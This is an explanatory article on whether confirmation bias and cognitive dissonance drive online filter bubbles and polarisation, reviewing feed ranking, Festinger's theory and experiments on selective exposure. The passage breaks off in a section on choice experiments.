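# Confirmation bias and cognitive dissonance as causes of online filter bubbles

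## The claim that psychological biases build filter bubbles

A filter bubble is the narrowed range of information a user sees when a platform, such as a search engine, social network or video site, personalises what it shows them. Many people believe that human psychology creates these bubbles. They argue that people prefer content they agree with, platforms use their clicks to supply more of it, and the public polarises as a result. Two American writers did much to spread this idea, though they had rather different worries.

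In *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein was concerned with news that people choose for themselves. He used the technologist Nicholas Negroponte's phrase "the Daily Me" for a news package whose reader picks every component in advance. Someone who reads a city newspaper runs into stories about Germany or the minimum wage that they would never have picked for a Daily Me. Sunstein thought that a mixed society needs those chance encounters, as well as experiences that most citizens share. In this early version of the argument, the reader does most of the filtering. In Sunstein's *A prison of our own design* (2017), social media companies such as Facebook are also part of the problem, because they can sort people into like-minded groups ever more efficiently.

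The activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" in a 2011 book of that name. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, describes "prediction engines" that extrapolate from what a person has done and what similar people like. Pariser saw three differences from older partisan media: each user is alone in the bubble, cannot see it, and never chose to enter it. A Fox News viewer can guess how the editors lean, but a friend of Pariser's never found out why searches for the oil company BP brought up investment news.

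Political agreement was only part of Pariser's complaint. In an interview for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser said that the bubble fills up with whatever most compels a person to click, and gave sex and gossip as examples. A feed made up entirely of celebrity divorces would be a filter bubble in this sense, even though it had no political slant. The argument that filter bubbles lead to polarisation therefore needs the further assumption that people click on what they agree with.

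An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly hear from others who share their views, whatever the cause. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a review of the social science, treats a filter bubble as an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the user. The distinction matters because no change to an algorithm will remove an echo chamber that a person creates by choosing to read only left-wing papers. But usage varies, and Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) deliberately use "echo chamber" for both in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*.

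### The psychological terms

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour one's existing beliefs. People usually do this without noticing. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, contrasts it with the work of a lawyer, who builds a one-sided case on purpose.

People also favour confirming evidence when they have nothing at stake. In a task Peter Wason devised in 1960, participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then tested only triplets that fitted the guess. If the real rule was "numbers increasing in size", every test came back positive and they never found their mistake. Participants had no emotional attachment to the rule they guessed, so Nickerson separates this unmotivated form of the bias from the motivated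 form, in which people defend beliefs they wish to keep. The motivated form overlaps with motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome.

Congeniality bias is the part of confirmation bias that concerns choice. Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, define it as a preference for selecting information that confirms prior beliefs. Researchers measure it by offering people items that agree or disagree with their views and recording which ones they choose. Platforms can observe this part of confirmation bias most easily because they can record clicks. If a reader opens an article they disagree with, dismisses it as weak and later remembers only its worst paragraph, they have shown plenty of confirmation bias, but the platform's records show little except interest.

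Selective exposure means choosing some information over other information because of one's existing views, so the reason for the choice matters. *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* recounts an old objection by the psychologists Freedman and Sears, who held that much apparent selectivity is incidental, because education, occupation and social ties bring people into contact with material they agree with but did not seek out for that reason. For example, a trade unionist who reads the union newsletter for news of pay negotiations still gets one-sided information.

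A popular explanation of selective exposure is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort said to arise when a person's beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. According to EBSCO's summary of the theory, Leon Festinger, who proposed it in 1957, compared this discomfort to hunger because it drives a person to relieve it. Avoiding news that challenges one's beliefs would be one way to do so. But Wason's participants had no such discomfort to relieve, so evidence of confirmation bias is not necessarily evidence of dissonance.

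Filter bubbles are supposed to affect attitudes and two kinds of polarisation. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of something, such as a politician, policy or brand. Attitude polarisation is the movement of opinions on issues towards opposite extremes. Affective polarisation is the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and their warmth towards the other. Affective polarisation can grow without attitude polarisation. For example, two neighbours may hold the same moderate views on tax that they held ten years ago but have stopped speaking to each other.

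Some writers include the outcome in their definition of the cause. *A Confirmation Bias View on Social Media Induced Polarisation During Covid-19* defines confirmation bias as a tendency that results in polarised views. Under that definition, no study could find the bias without polarisation, but researchers still need to find out whether one leads to the other.

### How a feed learns

A feed algorithm is software that selects and orders posts or videos for each user. It relies on engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, shares, replies and viewing time. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the software gathers candidate posts, looks up signals about them and the user's past behaviour, and predicts which ones are most likely to interest or engage the user. Meta counts likes, comments and reshares as explicit signals and viewing as an implicit one.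 X released its feed code in January 2026, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes a similar design in which a neural network uses the user's history and the probabilities of various actions to score each post. In simplified form, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each action by a weight and adds the results. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 5, a pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.15. An irritating post with a 4% chance of each scores 0.24, so it ranks higher. The user's response then becomes data for the next prediction.

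No term in that sum measures agreement, so the software will supply whatever people engage with, whether they agree with it or are annoyed by it.

### Four links

The claim that psychological biases create polarising filter bubbles can now be stated as a chain.

1. Users prefer content that agrees with their views.
2. The feed algorithm detects that preference and amplifies it.
3. Users therefore consume a more one-sided diet of information.
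4. That diet moves their attitudes, or their feelings about the other side.

An invented user, Ruth, votes for a left-wing party and mildly favours rent control. Her feed shows her a tenant's story about an eviction and an economist's argument that rent control reduces the supply of housing. Ruth reads the tenant's story to the end, likes it and scrolls past the economist's post (link 1). The software raises its estimate of how likely she is to engage with posts like the tenant's, and it ranks more of them near the top (link 2). Two months later, eight in ten of the housing posts she reads favour rent control, up from about half (link 3). She now supports a national rent freeze and thinks its opponents are callous (link 4).

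Any step in this story may fail to happen. Ruth may stop at the economist's post because it irritates her, and write a long reply. Or she may prefer the tenant's story for its photographs, in which case the software detects a preference for photographs. Or her feed may become one-sided while she still hears other views from the evening news and from her brother-in-law, who is a landlord. The Reuters Institute likewise argues that data from a single platform cannot show that anyone lives in an enclosed media space, because people get news from several places. Finally, Ruth may read two months of posts she agrees with and keep the same views as before, because she had already heard all the arguments.

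If any one of these usually happens, the claim does not explain polarisation. Ruth's views might still harden, perhaps because her party's leader backs the rent freeze, but her biases and her feed would not be the reason.

Sunstein offered group polarisation as a mechanism for link 4. People who discuss an issue with like-minded others tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. Sunstein gives two explanations, both with a lot of experimental support. The first is that members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for one side and find them persuasive. The second is that they want to be well thought of, so they shift towards the position that seems to prevail in the group. The effect is stronger when people think of themselves as a group with a shared identity.

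It is less clear how much of this applies to feeds, because the research is about people who deliberate with one another, while the user Pariser describes is alone. A one-sided set of arguments could still sway a solitary reader. But the wish to be well thought of requires an audience. A feed provides one when users can see who has liked what, but barely does when they watch videos from strangers.

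### The strong version

He and Fan (2025) make an ambitious version of the claim in *Emotion as a cross-layer mechanism in filter bubbles*, a short review in *Frontiers in Psychology*. They deny that algorithms alone produce bubbles. In their model, information passes through three filters, an idea they take from Geschke and colleagues (2019). The first filter is psychological. People choose the bubble because confirming their beliefs reduces uncertainty and keeps their sense of self coherent, which makes them feel stable and safe. The second filter is social, and consists of friends and groups who share an identity. They treat political opinions as a sign of membership and judge news partly by whether it comes from "us" or "them". The third filter is algorithms, which He and Fan call "preference amplifiers" that speed up existing tastes.

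Emotion plays a part in all three. Angry or threatened people look for support, bond with others who feel the same, and react strongly in ways that a ranking system detects. They may not even need a ranking system, since someone who searches for a hostile phrase gets hostile results. This is why He and Fan describe filter bubbles as systems of "cognitive coherence, identity protection, and affective regulation", and infer that showing people opposing views will not be enough to break them up. People who feel that their identity is threatened may respond to a challenge by becoming more extreme.

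This model is richer than the bare chain, and it explains why a person might stay in a bubble they could leave with one click. It is also hard to test. If agreeable content hardens people by reassuring them and hostile content hardens them by threatening them, then almost any movement outwards fits the model. He and Fan call the balance between social and algorithmic filtering a "parameterized interaction", but they give no parameters, so the model can't be used to predict how much of Ruth's hardening comes from each. They also acknowledge that the evidence consists mostly of one-off observations and platform records, and that few studies can establish causation.

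Other reviewers have read the literature differently. The Reuters Institute found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies and think that differences in method explain much of the disagreement. Researchers who map online networks and look for clusters of similar people often find echo chambers, while those who ask what people see across all their media tend not to. How to interpret a finding therefore depends on the kind of study it comes from and which link between psychological biases and filter bubbles that kind of study can test.

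### Reading the experiments

Researchers measure attitudes on all sorts of scales, so to compare results they convert them to standard deviations (s.d.). The standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. The effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by it:

effect size = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

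Suppose people rate their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If a month of one-sided posts lowers the average by 4 points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small (0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people who saw the posts would then be colder towards the opposing party than the average person who didn't, compared with 50% if the posts had no effect.

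With 100 people in each group, an estimated effect size also has a margin of error of roughly 0.28 standard deviations either way, which is too wide to distinguish a small effect from none. With 10,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 0.03, so a result near zero is evidence that any effect is very small.

Effects also shrink along a causal chain. Suppose a preference one s.d. stronger makes a feed 0.5 s.d. more one-sided, a feed one s.d. more one-sided tilts the whole diet by 0.5 s.d., and a diet one s.d. more tilted moves attitudes by 0.1 s.d. If the influence runs only along this path and in straight proportion, a preference one s.d. stronger moves attitudes by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.025 s.d. These figures are made up, but the multiplication applies to any such chain. Believers in the strong version can fairly reply that the chain is a loop. Ruth's hardened views make her choosier,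 and the process may repeat many times over her years on a platform. An experiment lasting a few weeks would capture only the first few rounds.

People with one-sided media diets tend to hold stronger views, but the diet may not be the cause. Strong views also lead people to one-sided sources, and growing up in a political household could produce both. Random assignment rules out these other explanations. If a coin toss decides who gets the one-sided feed, the two groups will be alike on average in upbringing, temperament and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between them that is too large to be due to chance must come from the feed.

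An experimenter who assigns Ruth a one-sided feed by coin toss can learn how such a feed affects people like her, which is link 4. Finding out whether her own clicks would have produced that feed takes a different study, because that depends on links 1 and 2.

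## Cognitive dissonance and its rivals as explanations of selective exposure

When Ruth scrolls past the economist's post on rent control, the platform can record the scroll but not her reason. The post may have made her uncomfortable, she may have thought it unreliable, or she may have opened the app to look for something else. In each case, the feed algorithm will probably show her fewer posts by economists. But anyone who wanted to broaden her reading would need to know the reason, because a reader who dislikes being challenged needs different help from one who distrusts economists.

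According to *Cognitive Dissonance or Credibility?* (Metzger, Hartsell and Flanagin, 2015), most researchers who explained selective exposure by cognitive dissonance had assumed dissonance was the cause without testing this. They offered people a choice of news sources, saw that people chose those that agreed with their views, and inferred that the others would have caused dissonance. The experiments below test that assumption, so they can help explain link 1, the preference for content that agrees with one's views. None of them involved a feed, so they can't show what a platform does with that preference.

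### Festinger's theory

Leon Festinger set out the theory in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). A cognition is anything a person knows or believes about the world, themselves or their own behaviour. Two cognitions are dissonant if one of them, taken alone, implies the opposite of the other. "I smoke" and "smoking will kill me" are the standard example.

1. A person becomes aware of cognitions that conflict.
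2. The conflict causes discomfort.
3. The discomfort drives the person to reduce the conflict. They can change their behaviour, change a belief, decide that the matter is unimportant, or find new beliefs that support what they already think or do.
4. Since new supporting beliefs have to come from somewhere, the person seeks information that supports their position and avoids information that challenges it.

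The amount of dissonance depends on how important the cognitions are and on what proportion of them conflict. If all of them are equally important, it is a simple fraction:

dissonance = conflicting cognitions / (conflicting + supporting cognitions)

Suppose Ruth has signed a petition for a rent freeze. She knows six facts that support her decision and four that count against it. If her dissonance is the share of these facts that count against her decision, it is 4/10. If she reads a tenants' newsletter and learns two more supporting facts, it falls to 4/12, although she hasn't answered any of the objections. If she instead reads an economist and learns two more opposing facts, it rises to 6/12. She can therefore control her dissonance by choosing what to read.

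As Metzger and colleagues note, Festinger wrote in 1964 that dissonance arises only after people have committed themselves to an attitude or an action. Signing the petition is such a commitment. Someone still choosing a car has good reason to read about all the models, but after buying one, they may prefer not to hear about the others. By the same reasoning, a person who has campaigned for a party should avoid hostile news more than a person who merely leans towards it.

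The amount of dissonance also matters. Festinger expected selective exposure to be strongest when dissonance is moderate, because people with very little have no motive to look for support, and people with a great deal are more likely to give up the belief than to keep protecting it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test by watching what people read. Unless researchers measure dissonance separately, both avoiding and reading opposing views are consistent with the theory.

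### Three rival explanations

The first rival explanation is the habit of testing a guess only with cases that fit it, as Wason's participants did with their triplets. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, called this habit the positive test strategy and argued that it works well in many everyday problems. It fails in Wason's task because the true rule is broader than the guess.

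For example, imagine 1,000 towns, of which 20 have rent control and 20 have unusually few evictions. Ruth suspects that these are the same towns, but only ten are on both lists. If she looks up a town with rent control, there is a 50% chance that it won't fit her theory. If she looks up a town without rent control, the chance is only about 1%, because just ten of those 980 towns have unusually few evictions. Checking towns with rent control, where her theory predicts few evictions, is therefore a much quicker way to discover that it's wrong.

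The same method works less well with a search engine. If Ruth types "rent control keeps tenants in their homes", she gets pages that match the phrase, and many of them will agree with it, so they are no longer a fair sample of towns. The positive test strategy can therefore explain why people find agreeable information even if they have no wish to be agreed with. It explains avoidance less well, because a person with this habit has no reason to turn away from a challenge they happen to see.

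Motivated reasoning, the second rival, does involve a wish. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion from the goal of reaching a particular one. Kunda argued that people with the second goal can't believe whatever they like, because they also want to look reasonable to themselves. They search their memories and the available evidence to build a case that might persuade a neutral observer. Metzger and colleagues infer that readers who want accuracy will search harder and choose more varied sources than readers who want support.

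Motivated reasoning is only partly a rival to dissonance, and Kunda drew on many dissonance experiments as evidence for it. Unlike dissonance, it can begin with a simple preference. A football fan who wants the referee's decision overturned will look for the camera angle that shows the foul, whether or not the fan's beliefs conflict.

The third rival explanation is that people may read agreeable sources because they think those sources are more likely to be right. A reader who follows the rules of probability exactly will do the same, so this preference is not necessarily a bias.

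Take a reader who is 80% sure of some claim and comes across an unfamiliar source. The reader thinks it equally likely that the source is accurate, in which case it is right 90% of the time, or that it is noise, in which case it is right 50% of the time. The source then contradicts the claim. An accurate source would do this if the claim were true and the source had made a mistake (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), or if the claim were false and the source had got it right (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). So an accurate source would contradict the claim 26% of the time, and a noisy one 50% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that this source is accurate:

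0.5 × 0.26 / (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 0.34

The reader's estimate has dropped from 50% to 34%. If the source had agreed with the claim, the corresponding figures would have been 74% and 50%, and the estimate would have risen to about 60%.

These judgements build up. Suppose two sources each report on five unrelated claims, and the reader is 80% sure of every one. The reader now gives a source that agrees all five times an 88% chance of being accurate, and a source that disagrees all five times a 4% chance. The reader trusts the first source and considers the second nearly worthless, without having felt anything unpleasant. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) builds an economic model of news on this kind of inference, in which newspapers slant their reports towards what readers already believe in order to look reliable.

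The inference is only as reliable as the reader's 80% confidence in the claim. Distrusting a source that keeps disagreeing is sensible if that confidence comes from years of varied experience. But if it comes from a one-sided feed, the reader will use the feed's slant as a reason to distrust whatever might correct it. A reader with no opinion, who is 50% sure of the claim, learns nothing about the source from either answer.

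The dissonance and credibility explanations make different predictions about opposing sources that the reader knows to be reliable. If the reader in the example already knew that the source was accurate, its contradiction would lower their belief in the claim from 80% to 31%. A reader who cares about the truth should want to hear from such a source, but one who wants to avoid dissonance should avoid it above all others, since it is the hardest to dismiss. With an unfamiliar or distrusted opponent, both explanations predict the same low interest, so most ordinary studies of news choice cannot distinguish between them.

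### Writing what one does not believe

Most experiments on dissonance test steps 1 to 3 of the theory and don't involve choosing news. They usually use a method called induced compliance, in which researchers get people to do something that conflicts with an attitude and then check whether the attitude changes.

In the best-known example, Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) gave students an hour of tedious tasks, such as turning pegs, then paid some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to +5, students paid $1 later rated the tasks at 1.35 on average, those paid $20 at −0.05, and a control group who told no lie at −0.45. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, and that students paid $1 lacked that reason and so reduced the conflict by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad.

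Later researchers varied freedom of choice instead of money. They asked students to write in favour of something the students opposed, and reminded only some of them that they were free to refuse. A student with no choice can blame the experimenter, so dissonance theory predicts that those who felt free will change their minds more. Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found this in 1983 with an essay supporting an alcohol ban on campus. But they had only ten students in each group, and their effect of 2.4 standard deviations was implausibly large.

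In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran a much bigger version, for which they recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In nearly all the laboratories, the topic was a rise in tuition fees at the students' own university. Before the experiment, the students' average support for the proposal was about 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers randomly assigned them to write in favour of it with a reminder that they could refuse, to write in favour of it without the reminder, or to suggest other policies for the university to consider.

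The main comparison included 3,822 people. It excluded students who guessed the study's purpose or were about to leave the university, disrupted sessions, and one laboratory where more than half the participants dropped out.

| | Opposing essay, free choice | Opposing essay, low choice | Neutral essay, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the proposal afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
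| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer to refuse, as intended, but it made no difference to their attitudes. The effect of free choice on support for the proposal was −0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.04. Earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) had estimated the effect in such experiments at 0.51 or 0.81.

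Both groups who wrote essays arguing for the proposal ended up slightly more favourable to it than the neutral group, by 0.26 s.d. in the free-choice case. Vaidis and colleagues suggest that this may support Festinger's original idea, in which inconsistency matters most and choice is secondary. Another possible explanation is that people who spend five minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees find some of them convincing.

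The students' reports of their feelings don't settle the matter. Arguing for the proposal made them more uncomfortable (by 0.22 s.d.) and more conflicted (by 0.58 s.d.) than writing a neutral essay, which gives some support to step 2 of the theory. If discomfort then drove the change of attitude, the most uncomfortable students should have changed their attitudes most. But among those who wrote freely, the most uncomfortable were the least favourable to the proposal afterwards. Perhaps the students who most hated the fee rise found the essay hardest to write and were also the least likely to change their minds. Or perhaps changing their minds made students feel better, since they reported their attitudes first and their feelings later. To find out, researchers would have to vary the discomfort itself.

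### The dispute over the replication

Defenders of the theory found several faults with the experiment, and Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered them for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, for instance, had pointed out that students without the reminder still felt moderately free, so they might have experienced dissonance too. The objection is serious because it would explain why the two essay groups looked alike. Sleegers and colleagues concede that the freedom ratings were higher than in most earlier work. But they found nine earlier studies with even higher ratings in the low-choice group, and the researchers who ran those studies had all interpreted their results as support for the theory.

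Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling instead of by assigned group. Among students who argued for the proposal, only those who reported high freedom of choice moved towards it. The theory predicts this, but the comparison is no longer randomised. Sleegers and colleagues reply that students with strong views about fees may both feel less free while writing and be less willing to change their views. Pauer and colleagues' result justifies running a better experiment on choice but can't replace it.

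The Harmon-Joneses also thought that the essays were too long, that a short unrelated task beforehand may have weakened the effect, and that students may have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic. The essays were at most three short paragraphs and took no more than five minutes. If the pandemic had masked the students' dissonance, it should also have masked the difference between the opposing and neutral essays, but that difference still appeared. On the unrelated task, Sleegers and colleagues reply that people are almost always in the middle of something, such as washing dishes, so an effect that easily weakened would rarely occur in ordinary life. The same would apply to social media feeds, where people read dozens of unrelated posts between the ones that challenge them.

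A preprint called *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* makes the more practical complaint that the team never mentions trying out the whole procedure before sending it to 39 laboratories. Vaidis and colleagues did pretest 15 essay topics to find ones that students opposed and cared about, but this would not have revealed a fault in the script experimenters used to offer a choice.

The older evidence has worse problems. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 earlier studies that used the essay method and varied choice. The average group had about 17 people and the largest had 70, but detecting a typical effect in social psychology with reasonable reliability takes about 86. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, so nobody knows how many similar experiments failed and went unpublished. In 2025, Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues continued the argument by publishing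 recommendations for sound laboratory methods in replications. *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don't?*, a post on a critic's blog, Replication Index, objects that journals report far more successes than studies with so little statistical power could produce.

Freedom of choice seems to have little effect on attitudes in experiments of this kind. This is evidence against the standard version of dissonance theory, and weaker evidence against the idea that people dislike inconsistency. The experiments don't test step 4, because nobody in them chose what to read.

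### Liking what one has chosen

In another classic method, used by Jack Brehm in 1956, people rated household products, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated the products again. The chosen product's rating tended to go up and the rejected one's down. According to dissonance theory, the good points of the rejected product conflict with the decision, so people play them down.

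Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that ratings would spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a man's true liking for two posters is 6.5 and 5.5 out of 10, but because his ratings vary a little from moment to moment, he gives both a 6. Asked to choose, he will probably take the one he really prefers. When he rates them again, his scores will on average be closer to 6.5 and 5.5. The gap has grown from zero to one point, and the experimenter concludes that the choice caused a preference that it only revealed. To check this, Chen and Risen had some people give both sets of ratings before they chose. The ratings still spread apart, which the choice could not have caused because it came afterward.

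Newer experiments correct for the artefact, either by subtracting the spread in ratings that appears when people choose last or by preventing the choice from revealing existing preferences. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) used the second method, asking people to choose between holiday destinations they could not see. Participants still came to like the destinations they believed they had picked. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies and found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, so choosing something seems to make people like it somewhat more. This supports Festinger's emphasis on commitment, but it doesn't show that discomfort is the cause. The finding might also mean that people who follow a commentator come to like that commentator more because they chose to.

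Doubts about the method persist. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, a plan for a study of cultural differences, cites them as a reason for using the essay data from Vaidis and colleagues.

### The flying saucer group

The most famous story about dissonance comes from an observational study. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences, along with several paid observers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that the believers had avoided publicity until the prophecy failed, and then became more convinced and began to seek converts. If their account is accurate, the believers reacted to contrary evidence by looking for support.

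*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive to challenge nearly all of this. The group had already been spreading its message for months. In September 1954, a magazine published a letter about the prophecy by Charles Laughead, one of Martin's main followers, though *When Prophecy Fails* claims that no recipient printed it. The researchers' own notes from 18 December, before the flood was due, describe "a great deal of proselytizing". After the prophecy failed, the group soon broke up, and Martin never promoted the prophecy in her many later writings.

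The researchers also helped to produce what they observed. Martin's followers regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead answered with a speech about keeping faith. Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin wrote the message saying that the group's goodness had saved the world.

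Kelly has strong evidence about recruitment and the researchers' conduct, but weaker evidence that belief collapsed. Martin later told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that their spirits had been lifted instead. Kelly counts these remarks as retreats, but they also look a lot like step 3 of Festinger's theory, in which people revise one belief to protect the rest. Similarly, the historian Aaron Gulyas notes in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Gulyas thinks the study's flaws undermine the concept of dissonance less than Kelly does.

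Even if the book had been accurate, it would have described one small group, about a third of whom were researchers or their observers. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group whose prophecies also failed, and neither group responded with new enthusiasm. The story should no longer serve as evidence that contradiction makes people seek support.

### Measuring discomfort in people who read the news

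Metzger and colleagues tested the theory on news, and believed they were the first to measure dissonance in a study of selective exposure to the media. They showed each of 2,146 American adults from a nationally representative panel a screenshot of one story on a news website. The site was Fox News, NPR, CNN or one of three political blogs. The story was about same-sex marriage in Washington, D.C., or cuts to Planned Parenthood, and the researchers had written conservative, liberal and balanced versions of each. They assigned the site and story at random.

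Participants then answered nine questions about dissonance on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated the site's credibility and said how likely they were to choose it over another source in future. The averages for people who identified with a party were as follows.

| | Opposing source | Agreeing source | Balanced source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort (1–5) | 2.92 | 2.36 | 2.58 |
| Credibility (1–5) | 2.31 | 3.05 | 3.14 |
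| Likelihood of choosing it again (1–5) | 1.70 | 2.52 | 2.34 |

Opposing sources caused more discomfort than agreeing ones, as dissonance theory predicts. Yet Metzger and colleagues conclude that their results "refute the cognitive dissonance explanation". They consider the discomfort too low to drive anyone's choices, since even the highest average was just below the midpoint of the scale. They also note that balanced sources caused more discomfort than agreeing ones, but people were not significantly less willing to return to them. Credibility, unlike discomfort, followed the same pattern as willingness to return, with balanced and agreeing sources rated about equally credible.

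Both reasons are weaker than they look. Opposing and agreeing sources differed by 0.56 points in discomfort and 0.74 points in credibility. Judging by the published margins of error, the discomfort gap is roughly 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect, and the credibility gap is roughly 1, so the two reactions were of similar size.

The discomfort and credibility explanations predict different changes in people's willingness to return to balanced sources. Opposing sources caused 0.56 points more discomfort than agreeing ones and lowered willingness by 0.82 points, or about 1.5 points of willingness per point of discomfort. Balanced sources caused 0.22 points more discomfort than agreeing ones, so at that rate willingness should fall by about 0.32. It fell by 0.18, with a margin of error of about 0.19 either way, so the prediction is within range. Credibility predicts a rise of 0.10, since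 people found balanced sources slightly more credible than agreeing ones. This is a crude calculation based on group averages, but it gives no reason to prefer the credibility explanation.

Another problem is that Metzger and colleagues excluded everyone who misjudged the political slant of the site they saw, and analysed independents separately. This left about 690 of the 2,146 people in the comparison of discomfort. Everyone who remained in the balanced group had rated their site at the exact midpoint between liberal and conservative. A Republican who thought CNN leaned left was therefore excluded, even though this is the sort of person who might find CNN unpleasant. Excluding people because of how they reacted to the site also undoes some of the benefit of assigning sites at random.

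The dissonance scale was new, and some of its questions measure things other than discomfort. "I regret reading this news story" and "I felt uncomfortable while reading this news story" are reasonable signs of discomfort, but people also scored higher if they disagreed with the article or did not like the source. A calm reader who disagrees with Fox News would score higher without feeling any dissonance, so the real gap in discomfort may be smaller than 0.56, which helps the critics of dissonance theory. But the mixed questions also make it hard to say that 2.92 is a low level of discomfort.

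Participants also did not choose their sources. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that people might feel more dissonance if they had picked an opposing source themselves, as Festinger's emphasis on commitment would suggest. What people say they will read may also differ from what they click on, and some participants may have wanted to sound open-minded about balanced news.

Better measures would not separate dissonance from perceived credibility as explanations, because one way to reduce dissonance is to decide that the source of an unwelcome fact is unreliable. If Ruth feels uncomfortable when she reads the economist, concludes that economists are paid by landlords, and then feels better, she will report low discomfort and low credibility. Metzger and colleagues take this pattern as evidence against dissonance, though they leave for later research the question of whether people discredit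 sources to reduce dissonance. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by randomly giving some opposing sources a proven record of accuracy and seeing whether people then choose those sources more often.

The answers from political independents suggest that credibility has some effect of its own. Independents rated balanced sources at 2.98 for credibility and slanted ones at 2.38, and were more willing to return to the balanced ones. They had no party to defend, although many presumably had opinions about abortion or same-sex marriage.

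### Expected and actual discomfort

Metzger and colleagues measured how people felt after reading, but someone who avoids a source can act only on how they expect to feel. In *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts*, Charles Dorison, Julia Minson and Todd Rogers (2019) found that Hillary Clinton's supporters expected to feel worse while watching Donald Trump's inaugural address than they did when they watched it. Democrats and Republicans also overestimated how bad they would feel about speeches by senators from the opposing party.

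People who can choose what they read may therefore avoid opposing news even if those who have no choice feel only mild discomfort when reading it. Festinger's fourth step could then depend on people overestimating their discomfort, in which case more experience of reading the other side would somewhat weaken the preference in link 1. But people may also dread a speech because they expect to be bored or to hear lies, neither of which is dissonance. The experiments so far support the claim that opposing news is somewhat unpleasant and seems much less trustworthy, but they don't show which reaction comes first.

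## Experiments on what people choose to read

If Ruth prefers posts that agree with her (link 1), she should pick them even when opposing posts are just as easy to reach. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s. A participant states an opinion, reports a habit such as smoking, or makes a decision, such as whether the defendant in an imaginary trial is guilty. The experimenter then offers a list of articles on the same subject, usually half on each side, and counts how many from each side the participant asks to read. Participants who choose more articles that agree with them show a congeniality bias. In an early study, J. Stacy Adams (1961) asked mothers whether heredity or upbringing matters more to a child's development, then let them choose a speech to hear. Most chose the speech that supported their own view.

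The experimenter controls the list, so a lopsided set of choices must come from the participants or from chance. This makes the task a good test of link 1, but it can't test link 2 because the list doesn't change based on what people pick.

### The dispute over whether the preference exists

By 1965 the results were so mixed that Jonathan Freedman and David Sears doubted that people generally preferred information supporting their views. They reviewed 14 reports and found that laboratory experiments contradicted such a preference about as often as they supported it. In their own mock-trial experiment, participants who had voted to convict preferred articles for the other side by one standard deviation when the articles promised new information.

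Outside the laboratory, people did seem to receive mostly information they agreed with. Freedman and Sears attributed this to people's surroundings, as with the trade unionist's newsletter, and called it "de facto" selective exposure. Two later reviewers, John Cotton (1985) and Dieter Frey (1986), had about twice as many reports and were more favorable to the original idea. They thought that the preference appears under some conditions, such as strong commitment to a view, and that experimenters need to control for how new and how useful each article is.

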